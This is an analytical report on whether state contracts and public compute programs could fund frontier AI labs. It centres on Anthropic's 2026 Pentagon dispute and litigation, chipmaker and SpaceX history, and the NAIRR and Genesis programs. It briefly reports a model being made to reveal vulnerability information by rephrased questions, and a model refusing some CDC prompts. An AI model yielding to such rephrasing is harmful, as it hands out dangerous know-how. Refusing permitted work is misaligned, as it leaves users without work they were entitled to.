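# Could Government Contracts and State Funding Replace Commercial Revenue for Frontier AI Labs?

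## Anthropic's break with the Pentagon and what it cost

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, need large amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run those models. They pay for it mostly with commercial income from customers and private investors, who give them reason to release strong models quickly. Governments could supply some of the money instead, but they usually want something in return.

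Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, held one of several agreements that the Pentagon signed with such companies in 2025. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years. In February 2026 it turned down the terms of a follow-up deal. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude the next day, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The episode is an imperfect test of what happens when a lab takes state money and then refuses one of its conditions, because a court suspended much of the punishment after four weeks and Anthropic's business was growing fast at the time.

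### The two refused uses

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them a looser usage policy than it gave commercial customers. The policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For about two years, nobody at the Pentagon treated those exclusions as a danger. The Pentagon's own security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while both exclusions were in force.

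In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped all but two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memo requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on contract documents the outlet sued to obtain, traces the final quarrel to a follow-up deal for classified networks.

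Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Hegseth on February 24. According to an account that the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then said that if Anthropic still refused by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense, and take Claude without the restrictions.

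Amodei refused in public on the 26th. Trump issued his order in a social media post the following afternoon, giving agencies that already relied on Claude six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Within days, agencies not involved in the dispute, including the Treasury and the federal personnel office, began cutting off Claude. The formal designation followed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had run the negotiations and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close here."

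### The case for unrestricted use and the case for limits

The government argues that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and that the officials who give the orders answer to an elected president. In its view, a company that writes further limits into its contract gains a say in military decisions without that accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations.

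Michael's objection was more practical. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. No commander would want to wait on that call. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and the government's lawyers cited Claude's refusal in 2025 of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Thayer (2026) made the general point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the military unsure what it can count on. Even an early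 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, that found serious legal faults in the designation granted that Claude posed "concerning vendor reliability issues."

Anthropic's case rested mostly on what its engineers knew about the product. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing statutes, so a promise to obey the law offers less protection than it seems to. Claude might also gather more information about Americans than the official using it intended. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

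The record gives little support to the veto charge. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department typed into Claude. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike on the first day of the Iran war, he did not know. Michael did not point to any operation that the company had stopped. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use the executive asked about, and the company had worked with the CDC to fix the refusals, which came from the ordinary commercial model. But the same facts weaken Anthropic's position, because a limit that the developer can neither monitor nor enforce depends on the customer keeping its word.

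It is also unclear how much the Pentagon objected to the two limits themselves. OpenAI reached its own classified-network agreement on the day of the deadline and says the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Amodei called that arrangement "safety theater" to his staff. The government has blacked out the contract's entire section on system oversight, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI won a real restriction or only restated existing law. If the restriction is real, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

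### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth acted under two statutes, which led to cases in two courts. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that section in California, together with the two social media orders. The other designation came under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, and challenges to it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an order in that case.

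Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. Her central finding in the California order was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The two exclusions had been in place for years while Anthropic received praise and security clearances, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond before the ban.

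Lin then considered Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the department is running it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. The government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that a future version might arrive with a hidden fault. Lin replied that many software suppliers could deliver a product with such a fault, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic in particular. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin concluded that openly refusing a contract term does not pose that risk. She also found that Hegseth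 had skipped steps that Congress required, such as explaining to its committees why milder measures would not work.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the second designation. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order a resounding victory for military readiness in a post included in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

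On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. In effect, they accepted that a developer's power to influence its own models can be a security risk. They had hinted at this at the May hearing, when both suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough to see a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas said the model might not work as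 the government wanted, and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

Both courts considered much the same residual fear, that a developer might quietly change its next model, but they disagreed about whether that fear plus a loss of trust was enough. Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different statutes. The appeals court's ruling has much broader implications. Every frontier lab trains its own models and nobody can fully inspect any of them, so little of the court's reasoning is specific to Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

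Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. The court had not answered by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, since it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic is out of defense contracts but may still sell to the rest of the government.

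Even a complete victory in court would not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. Lin made clear that the department may choose any AI supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. A lab that depends on government orders could therefore still lose its revenue even if a court reversed its blacklisting.

### Moving the work to other suppliers

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline at the start of September that the department nearly met. Michael estimated on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, with the rest due by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that the software company Palantir runs for the military, had moved months earlier. The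 replacements include OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and in May the department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies in all.

The Intercept, citing a Wall Street Journal report from March, reported that the military command for the Middle East kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran after Hegseth's ban, including to identify targets. Other parts of the government were meanwhile moving back toward Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

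Michael says that the change has gone very well and that military users of Maven prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, though he is not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer did the work of four hours on government systems. That is also weak evidence about the models, because the official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's platform, where users cannot build agents or connect the AI to their email. Michael argues more persuasively that the department was wrong to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it, because by his account the industry's lead can change from one month or even one week to the next. If the Pentagon follows his advice and always keeps several suppliers, no lab can expect to become indispensable to it, and each can expect to lose its place within about half a year.

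### How the terms spread

Hegseth's January memo requires the any-lawful-use term in every Pentagon AI contract instead of leaving it to negotiation. The eight suppliers cleared in May agreed to deployment for "lawful operational purposes."

Civilian agencies have moved more slowly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the standing contracts through which much of the government buys, has drafted an AI clause covering the government's data rights and the safeguards on AI products. A clause in those contracts would be the obvious way to extend Pentagon-style terms to suppliers that have never sold to the military. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that the clause was still a draft as of May 12. GSA first considered it for one periodic update of the contracts, then postponed it to the next after industry asked for more time. GSA's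 advance notice of that next update, due in June, did not list the clause, though the agency had not announced another delay.

### What the break cost

The direct loss of state money was small. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million but didn't commit the government to spending that much. It is also unclear whether Anthropic lost all of the remaining money. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, records that the department canceled its contracts with the company, but the government's lawyers told Lin that nobody had terminated Anthropic's federal contracts yet.

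The larger danger was losing business from private customers. Anthropic estimated in the California case that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the two-year agreement. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had every reason to make the harm look large, but the government did not rebut its figures. The figures also assume that Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic would stay in force, and the government later admitted that no law allowed the ban.

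The losses in the record are smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had fears or doubts about dealing with it, and defense contractors began to review their reliance on Claude, many with the aim of ending it.

Anthropic grew over the same months. The government's lawyers cited April and June reports of its rising revenue as proof that the designation had done it no real harm. Its valuation was near $1 trillion in June. It went public on November 19 with a base offering that the Associated Press put at about $81 billion, some 400 times the Pentagon contract's ceiling.

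Lin rightly gave the growth little weight as evidence. She had suspended the broadest measures on March 26, so the April and June reports describe Anthropic under a much lighter penalty than the one it was suing over. The designation that stayed in force applied only to defense work. Demand for AI was also rising across the industry, and Anthropic released new models that businesses wanted. The publicity may have won it some customers, although the court record documents only customers who were frightened. A company can also grow quickly while losing billions that it would otherwise have earned, so measuring the loss requires an estimate of what Anthropic's revenue would have been without the dispute.

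The growth does show that a lab funded mainly from elsewhere could lose most of its Pentagon business and keep growing. Anthropic could turn down Hegseth's terms because other customers and investors were paying for its compute. A lab that relied on the department for most of its compute funding would have had three days, from the February 24 meeting to the deadline, to choose between keeping its usage policy and being able to train its next model.

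### The June export-control action

Commercial income did not protect Anthropic from government action, however. On Friday, June 12, the company announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, summarizes press reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken this finding to the White House. According to some reports, they went to Anthropic first. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would provide the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as a normal feature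 of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, objected that there was nothing "open and public" about how the government was judging the risk.

Nothing in this account shows that the order continued the contract dispute. Another department issued it, under different powers and for a stated reason unrelated to weapons or surveillance. Hegseth still used it to revive the dispute, posting two days after the announcement that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

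The Commerce order was also more alarming for a lab's finances than the Pentagon's actions. The Pentagon had stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to scare off its other customers. Commerce took a product away from paying customers within days of its launch, and the company had no contract it could refuse. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. By November, Anthropic was selling a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

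## Industries that grew on government orders: microchips and SpaceX

Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon business and kept growing because private customers and investors funded it. The first makers of integrated circuits, by contrast, depended on the federal government, which in 1962 bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, also relied heavily on government contracts in its early years, and it now owns a frontier lab, xAI. In both cases, government orders supported a new product at first, and commercial revenue then grew much larger than government revenue.

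### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines transistors and the other parts of a circuit on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first in 1958, without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor found a practical way to manufacture them the next year. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in the industry, reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for a different way to shrink electronics at the time. The Army spent $26 million on its approach. Kilby's device didn't fit any of these programs, but the Air Force soon gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop it.

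The armed services helped the chip industry more by buying chips than by managing research. Private buyers were wary of integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using them in its 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon program would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Purchases for those two computers drove the market through 1964, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history.

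The figures below come from two tables that Slomovic reprints. The economist John Tilton, who compiled the chip figures, had to estimate the government's purchases for the first three years.

| Year | All US integrated circuit shipments ($ millions) | Federal purchases ($ millions) | Federal share | Federal share of all semiconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 35% |
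| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 28% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 28% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 27% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 27% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 25% |

Commercial buyers overtook the government in microchip purchases in 1967. Government purchases rose every year from 1963 to 1968, but private purchases grew faster, from about $1 million to nearly $200 million.

Falling prices brought in private buyers, though the exact prices are poorly documented. A post in the online forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy* says MIT paid $1,000 each for its first order of Apollo chips and $15 each for its 1963 orders, and that the same basic chips cost $1.58 each in 1969. The post is a weak source, and its figure for the government's share in 1963 differs from Tilton's. But a steep fall is plausible. In May 1964, Electronics Magazine's *Electronics Newsletter* ran an item headlined "Is Price War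 On?"

Slomovic, drawing on the economist Richard Levin, gives several reasons the orders worked so well. The military was willing to pay high prices for the first units. In the middle and late 1950s it had paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices. Large orders also gave manufacturers practice, which lowers costs steeply in this industry. The government paid in installments as work progressed, so companies had cash before they delivered. It also wanted a second company to be able to make each chip, so know-how spread between manufacturers.

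The government was the only buyer of integrated circuits in 1962, but private customers bought 61 percent of all semiconductors that year, and integrated circuits made up less than 1 percent of the industry's shipments. So the government was supporting a new product in an industry that already had a large commercial business in transistors. If Apollo had dropped the chips, Texas Instruments would have lost a promising product line but kept the rest of its sales. A frontier lab living on government orders would have no comparable sales to fall back on, unless it belonged to a larger company.

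### After the commercial buyers took over

As the commercial market grew, chipmakers lost interest in military orders. The military wanted chips that could withstand unusual heat, cold and radiation, and it wanted suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Commercial customers bought far more chips and had fewer requirements. By 1973 the government's share of all semiconductor purchases had fallen to 6 percent, and the Pentagon struggled to get the most advanced technology.

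In 1979 the Pentagon started a program to develop very fast chips for weapons. The cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part, partly because the Pentagon might restrict what participants could sell elsewhere. The companies that did join spent about $300 million of their own money, probably hoping for commercial products, and then had to negotiate with the Pentagon over which commercial uses it would allow.

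The industry feared such restrictions from the start. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, worried that the military would classify it, and told the military about it only a week before the public announcement. Slomovic points out that Bell Labs could wait that long only because it had paid for the research itself.

### SpaceX's government income

NASA agreed in 2006 to help pay for a SpaceX rocket and capsule that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It eventually paid $396 million, in installments as SpaceX met development milestones. In December 2008, three months after the company first reached orbit, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. SpaceX was private and published no accounts, so NASA's exact share of its income in those years is not public, but the order was enormous for a company with one successful launch. The capsule made its first delivery in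 2012 and began carrying astronauts in 2020.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, attributes about one-fifth of its 2025 revenue to federal agencies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) cites the company's disclosures in putting the federal share at 25.2 percent in 2023, 24.2 percent in 2024 and 20.9 percent in 2025. The 2025 share comes to about $3.9 billion of the company's $18.7 billion in total revenue.

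SpaceX's main federal customers are NASA, the Pentagon, the General Services Administration and the intelligence agencies, according to Phillips (2026) in *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam*. They pay mostly for launches, spacecraft and satellites, but also for some AI products. SpaceX adapts its Starlink internet satellites for the military under the name Starshield, whose uses include target tracking and early missile warning (Washington Technology, *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*, 2026).

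The government depends on SpaceX too. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches and all five of NASA's American crew and cargo missions to the space station.

This income is less secure than its size suggests. Congress funds most programs one year at a time, even when the contract runs longer, and agencies can cancel or shrink a contract whenever it suits them. Most of the launch business is fixed-price, so SpaceX pays for any cost overruns. In the filing, SpaceX also warns investors that its government relationships may depend on which party holds the White House or Congress.

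Although NASA helped build its first cargo rocket two decades ago and it is now the government's main launch provider, SpaceX has some freedom to put its own projects first. It plans to put AI data centers in orbit, perhaps starting in 2028, and has told investors that it may launch its own payloads for that project ahead of additional government work.

### Who pays for xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, on February 2, 2026. Musk controlled both companies. xAI had already won one of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier labs, and the merger made it part of one of the government's most important contractors. Rocket and satellite contracts may now pay for Grok.

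SpaceX's launch division lost $657 million in 2025, mainly because the company spent $3 billion developing its next rocket, Starship. Only the division built around Starlink, its satellite internet service, made an operating profit. Starlink has some government customers, and SpaceX doesn't report how much of the division's profit comes from them, but consumers and businesses provide most of its revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* describes Starlink as funding the rest of the company.

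Even Starlink's profit is small compared with the AI division's spending. The table combines the filing's figures with later results from The Next Web, SiliconANGLE (2026), Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Capital spending here covers long-lasting assets, mostly data centers and chips.

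| $ billions | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI division: capital spending | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| AI division: revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Starlink division: operating profit | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

SpaceX's AI division spent about $40 billion on capital projects and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. If the company's federal revenue continued at its 2025 rate, it totaled about $2.9 billion over the same period. That would cover about 7 percent of the AI division's capital spending, even if SpaceX had no costs for launching rockets and running satellites.

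Most of the money came from investors and lenders. In 2025 SpaceX generated $6.8 billion in cash from operations and raised another $26.4 billion through financing. The share sale in June was even larger. Before the sale, 24/7 Wall St. put it at $75 billion, or about 19 years of federal revenue at the 2025 rate. SpaceX needed the money because, according to Peers's *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, it burned $16 billion in the second quarter, twice its revenue.

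By the fall, SpaceX's AI division was earning substantial revenue of its own, much of it from rival labs. Anthropic, which the Pentagon blacklisted in March, agreed in May to rent computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. At that rate, it would pay SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, $15 billion over a full year. That is nearly four times what SpaceX earned from the federal government in 2025.

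After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so that income is hardly more secure than a government contract. It also comes from another AI company that depends on the same boom. According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett argues that the data centers will need customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX has not disclosed how much of its AI revenue comes from such customers.

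State money helped xAI indirectly. NASA's early orders helped SpaceX build the rockets that launched Starlink, and Starlink's success presumably made it easier for SpaceX to raise money for AI. This would be hard to repeat for a lab without a successful consumer business.

The merger also gives both sides new leverage. The Pentagon can replace an AI model in months, but it has no quick replacement for the company that launches most of its satellites, so officials may be reluctant to punish xAI as they punished Anthropic. SpaceX would risk $3.9 billion a year in federal revenue, far more than Anthropic's agreement was worth, if it fell out with the government over Grok. That risk will probably make SpaceX more cautious about refusing the government's terms, though this has not yet been tested.

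### Why the orders were enough, and whether they would be now

The chips cost little compared with the programs that bought them. The federal government bought $402 million of integrated circuits from 1962 to 1968, perhaps $4 billion in today's money. Apollo alone cost about $25 billion at the time, so NASA could pay $1,000 for a chip without Congress having to vote on whether to support the chip industry. NASA's two early deals with SpaceX came to about $2 billion over roughly a decade, an amount that xAI's parent now spends on AI infrastructure every 11 days.

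The federal government could still afford a frontier lab. SpaceX's $40 billion in nine months is well above NASA's annual budget of about $25 billion, but it is a small fraction of what the country spends on defense. But the government could not conceal an AI program of this size in another program's budget, so Congress would have to approve it openly every year as the cost rose. Analysts cited by Gerut expect SpaceX's total capital spending to grow from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in fiscal 2028.

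Chipmakers and SpaceX could also plan around their orders. NASA's 2008 contract with SpaceX specified 12 flights. Once engineers had designed a chip into a missile's guidance system, the military needed that chip for as long as the missile remained in service. Congress could have cut the funding in either case, but canceling would have left the government with an unfinished missile or an unsupplied space station.

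AI model suppliers have no similar protection today. A lab can't finance a data center that lasts many years on orders that the Pentagon can move elsewhere within months, as it did with its orders for Claude. The government could fix this by committing to buy a set amount over several years, but it would then be less able to switch suppliers.

The biggest difference is that frontier AI already has private customers. IBM turned integrated circuits down, and in 2008 only governments needed cargo delivered to a space station. Early government orders supported both industries until prices fell and private customers appeared. In frontier AI, private customers' money has already pushed the cost of competing to a level that those early orders never had to match. A lab that gave up commercial income would need the state to replace all of it to keep pace with rivals that kept theirs.

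Government orders might still influence what labs build. The military's demand for parts that worked across a wide range of temperatures was a major reason manufacturers moved from germanium to silicon, which later became the industry's standard material. Similarly, if commercial customers were not asking for AI models that are harder to steal or easier to inspect, a government could pay extra for them, at far less cost than funding a lab.

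But the Pentagon had that kind of influence in 1960, when it and other federal agencies were buying nearly half of all semiconductors. By the 1980s it was a minor customer, and its fast-chip program had much less effect. The program met its first technical goal, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips, yet by 1988 only one weapon system, the F-111D jet, was receiving the new chips. Managers of other weapons programs were reluctant to risk using untried chips that still cost more than the older ones on the market.

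## National computing programs and who receives the compute

Compute is usually a frontier lab's largest cost, so a government could also support a lab by building supercomputers and letting the lab train models on them. The United States, the European Union and Britain all have public computing programs for AI, but these are mainly for scientists and smaller companies. In the American programs, the leading labs donate compute and model access instead of receiving compute.

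### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. It serves researchers who need more computing power than their institutions can afford. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot connected researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and that NSF is now making it permanent. NSF says the program has supported more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private-sector partners.

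Researchers and teachers at universities and nonprofits can apply for computing time, as can some small businesses with federal grants. OpenAI takes part as a donor.

The program owns little and has to get its computers from other federal programs, universities and companies. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the program. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* specifies that the award covers operations and coordination but not research or new infrastructure. In 2023, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing and other resources.

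### The Genesis Mission's money

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. Under the order, the department must connect its 17 national laboratories, several of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of scientific data in a single platform for AI-driven research. The program's goals are scientific and industrial, though supporters have compared it to the Manhattan Project. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), from the White House, lists challenges that include childhood cancer, the power grid and the faster design of nuclear weapon components, but does not list building a general-purpose model to rival ChatGPT or Claude.

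The program's published totals mix grants, donated services and money that Congress has not approved. The sums below, some of which may overlap, come from the White House, FedScoop, and Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

| Amount | Source and purpose | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | Energy Department, for a shared science cloud, scientific AI models and related projects | Announced in December 2025 |
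| $293 million | Energy Department, for research teams | First 278 projects chosen in July 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | Over 15 federal agencies, for grants, datasets and research facilities | Committed, with no breakdown by agency or year |
| $2.5 billion | Companies, in compute, model access, tokens and other help | Pledged |
| $1.2 billion | Energy Department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | Requested, and rejected by both chambers of Congress |
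| About $468 million | Genesis work in three Energy Department offices, fiscal 2027 | In a Senate draft |

Most of the $1.2 billion request was money the administration wanted to move out of the department's Office of Science, rather than new money for science, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Total funding for the department's science offices would have risen by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion, and biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The House bill gave the new AI office nothing and raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion.

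Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that it is a "decade-long endeavor" limited by a shortage of funding. By late November, almost two months into the fiscal year, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for it, and the department was running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. A lab that relied on the program for compute would start December without knowing how much it could use that fiscal year.

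### Labs as donors

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among 24 organizations that signed Genesis Mission agreements in December 2025, according to Invezz (2025). By October 2026, 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic is also contributing, despite Trump's February ban.

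OpenAI's $200 million pledge equals the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. It may cost OpenAI much less, because a company can value credits at the price it charges customers instead of what the computing costs it. Thousands of scientists also learn to use a company's products through the credits, and some may later pay for them. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, calls Microsoft's $60 million contribution "a mere drop in the bucket." It includes $20 million for engineering and support to help expand the use of Microsoft's cloud and AI.

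In return, the labs may benefit from government data. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes plans for government researchers to work with Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI on models trained on federal datasets that outsiders cannot otherwise use. Such data could make a lab's models better at science, but it doesn't give the lab money to buy chips.

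Companies also receive some of the research money. They outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 awards, partly because the department required large teams to include a private partner. But the $293 million averages about $1 million per project, which the companies share with the rest of their teams.

### The national laboratories' machines

The Energy Department is a large customer for chipmakers and cloud companies. The $1.2 billion request was meant to support three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics. Equinox, due in 2026, will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice will have 100,000. Oracle will supply the department with computing in the meantime, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure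 with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. The NNSA (2026), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, plans two more Nvidia-powered machines at Los Alamos.

Private companies will own some of the compute the government uses in the future. Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in computing for US government customers, PYMNTS reports. Amazon provides the capital and the government pays to use the machines, much as a lab rents compute from a cloud company.

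Frontier labs may in principle use the national laboratories' computers, which the House Science Committee describes as open to researchers from industry as well as universities. Under the department's usual rules, researchers who publish their results pay nothing, while companies that keep their results secret pay the full cost. A lab training its next commercial model would therefore get no subsidy. It would also have to compete with scientists for time, and training a frontier model could take up most of a machine for months.

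Solstice may work differently. Nvidia says the department will build it under a new partnership model, "including industry investments and use cases." The department probably needs the private money. Nvidia's chief executive priced Blackwell at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip when the company introduced it in 2024, so 100,000 chips would cost at least $3 billion, far more than the request for the entire AI office. Companies that invest will presumably expect a share of the machine. If a lab invested, it would pay for its share with commercial income and get a federal site to house it.

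### One lab's rent and the Energy Department's budget

Anthropic's rent to SpaceX is $15 billion a year, about 17 times what the Department of Energy spends on AI. The department's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts that spending at $888.9 million in fiscal 2026, for everything from grid software to weapons research. Even if Congress had granted the full $1.97 billion that the department requested for 2027, the rent would have been more than seven times as much.

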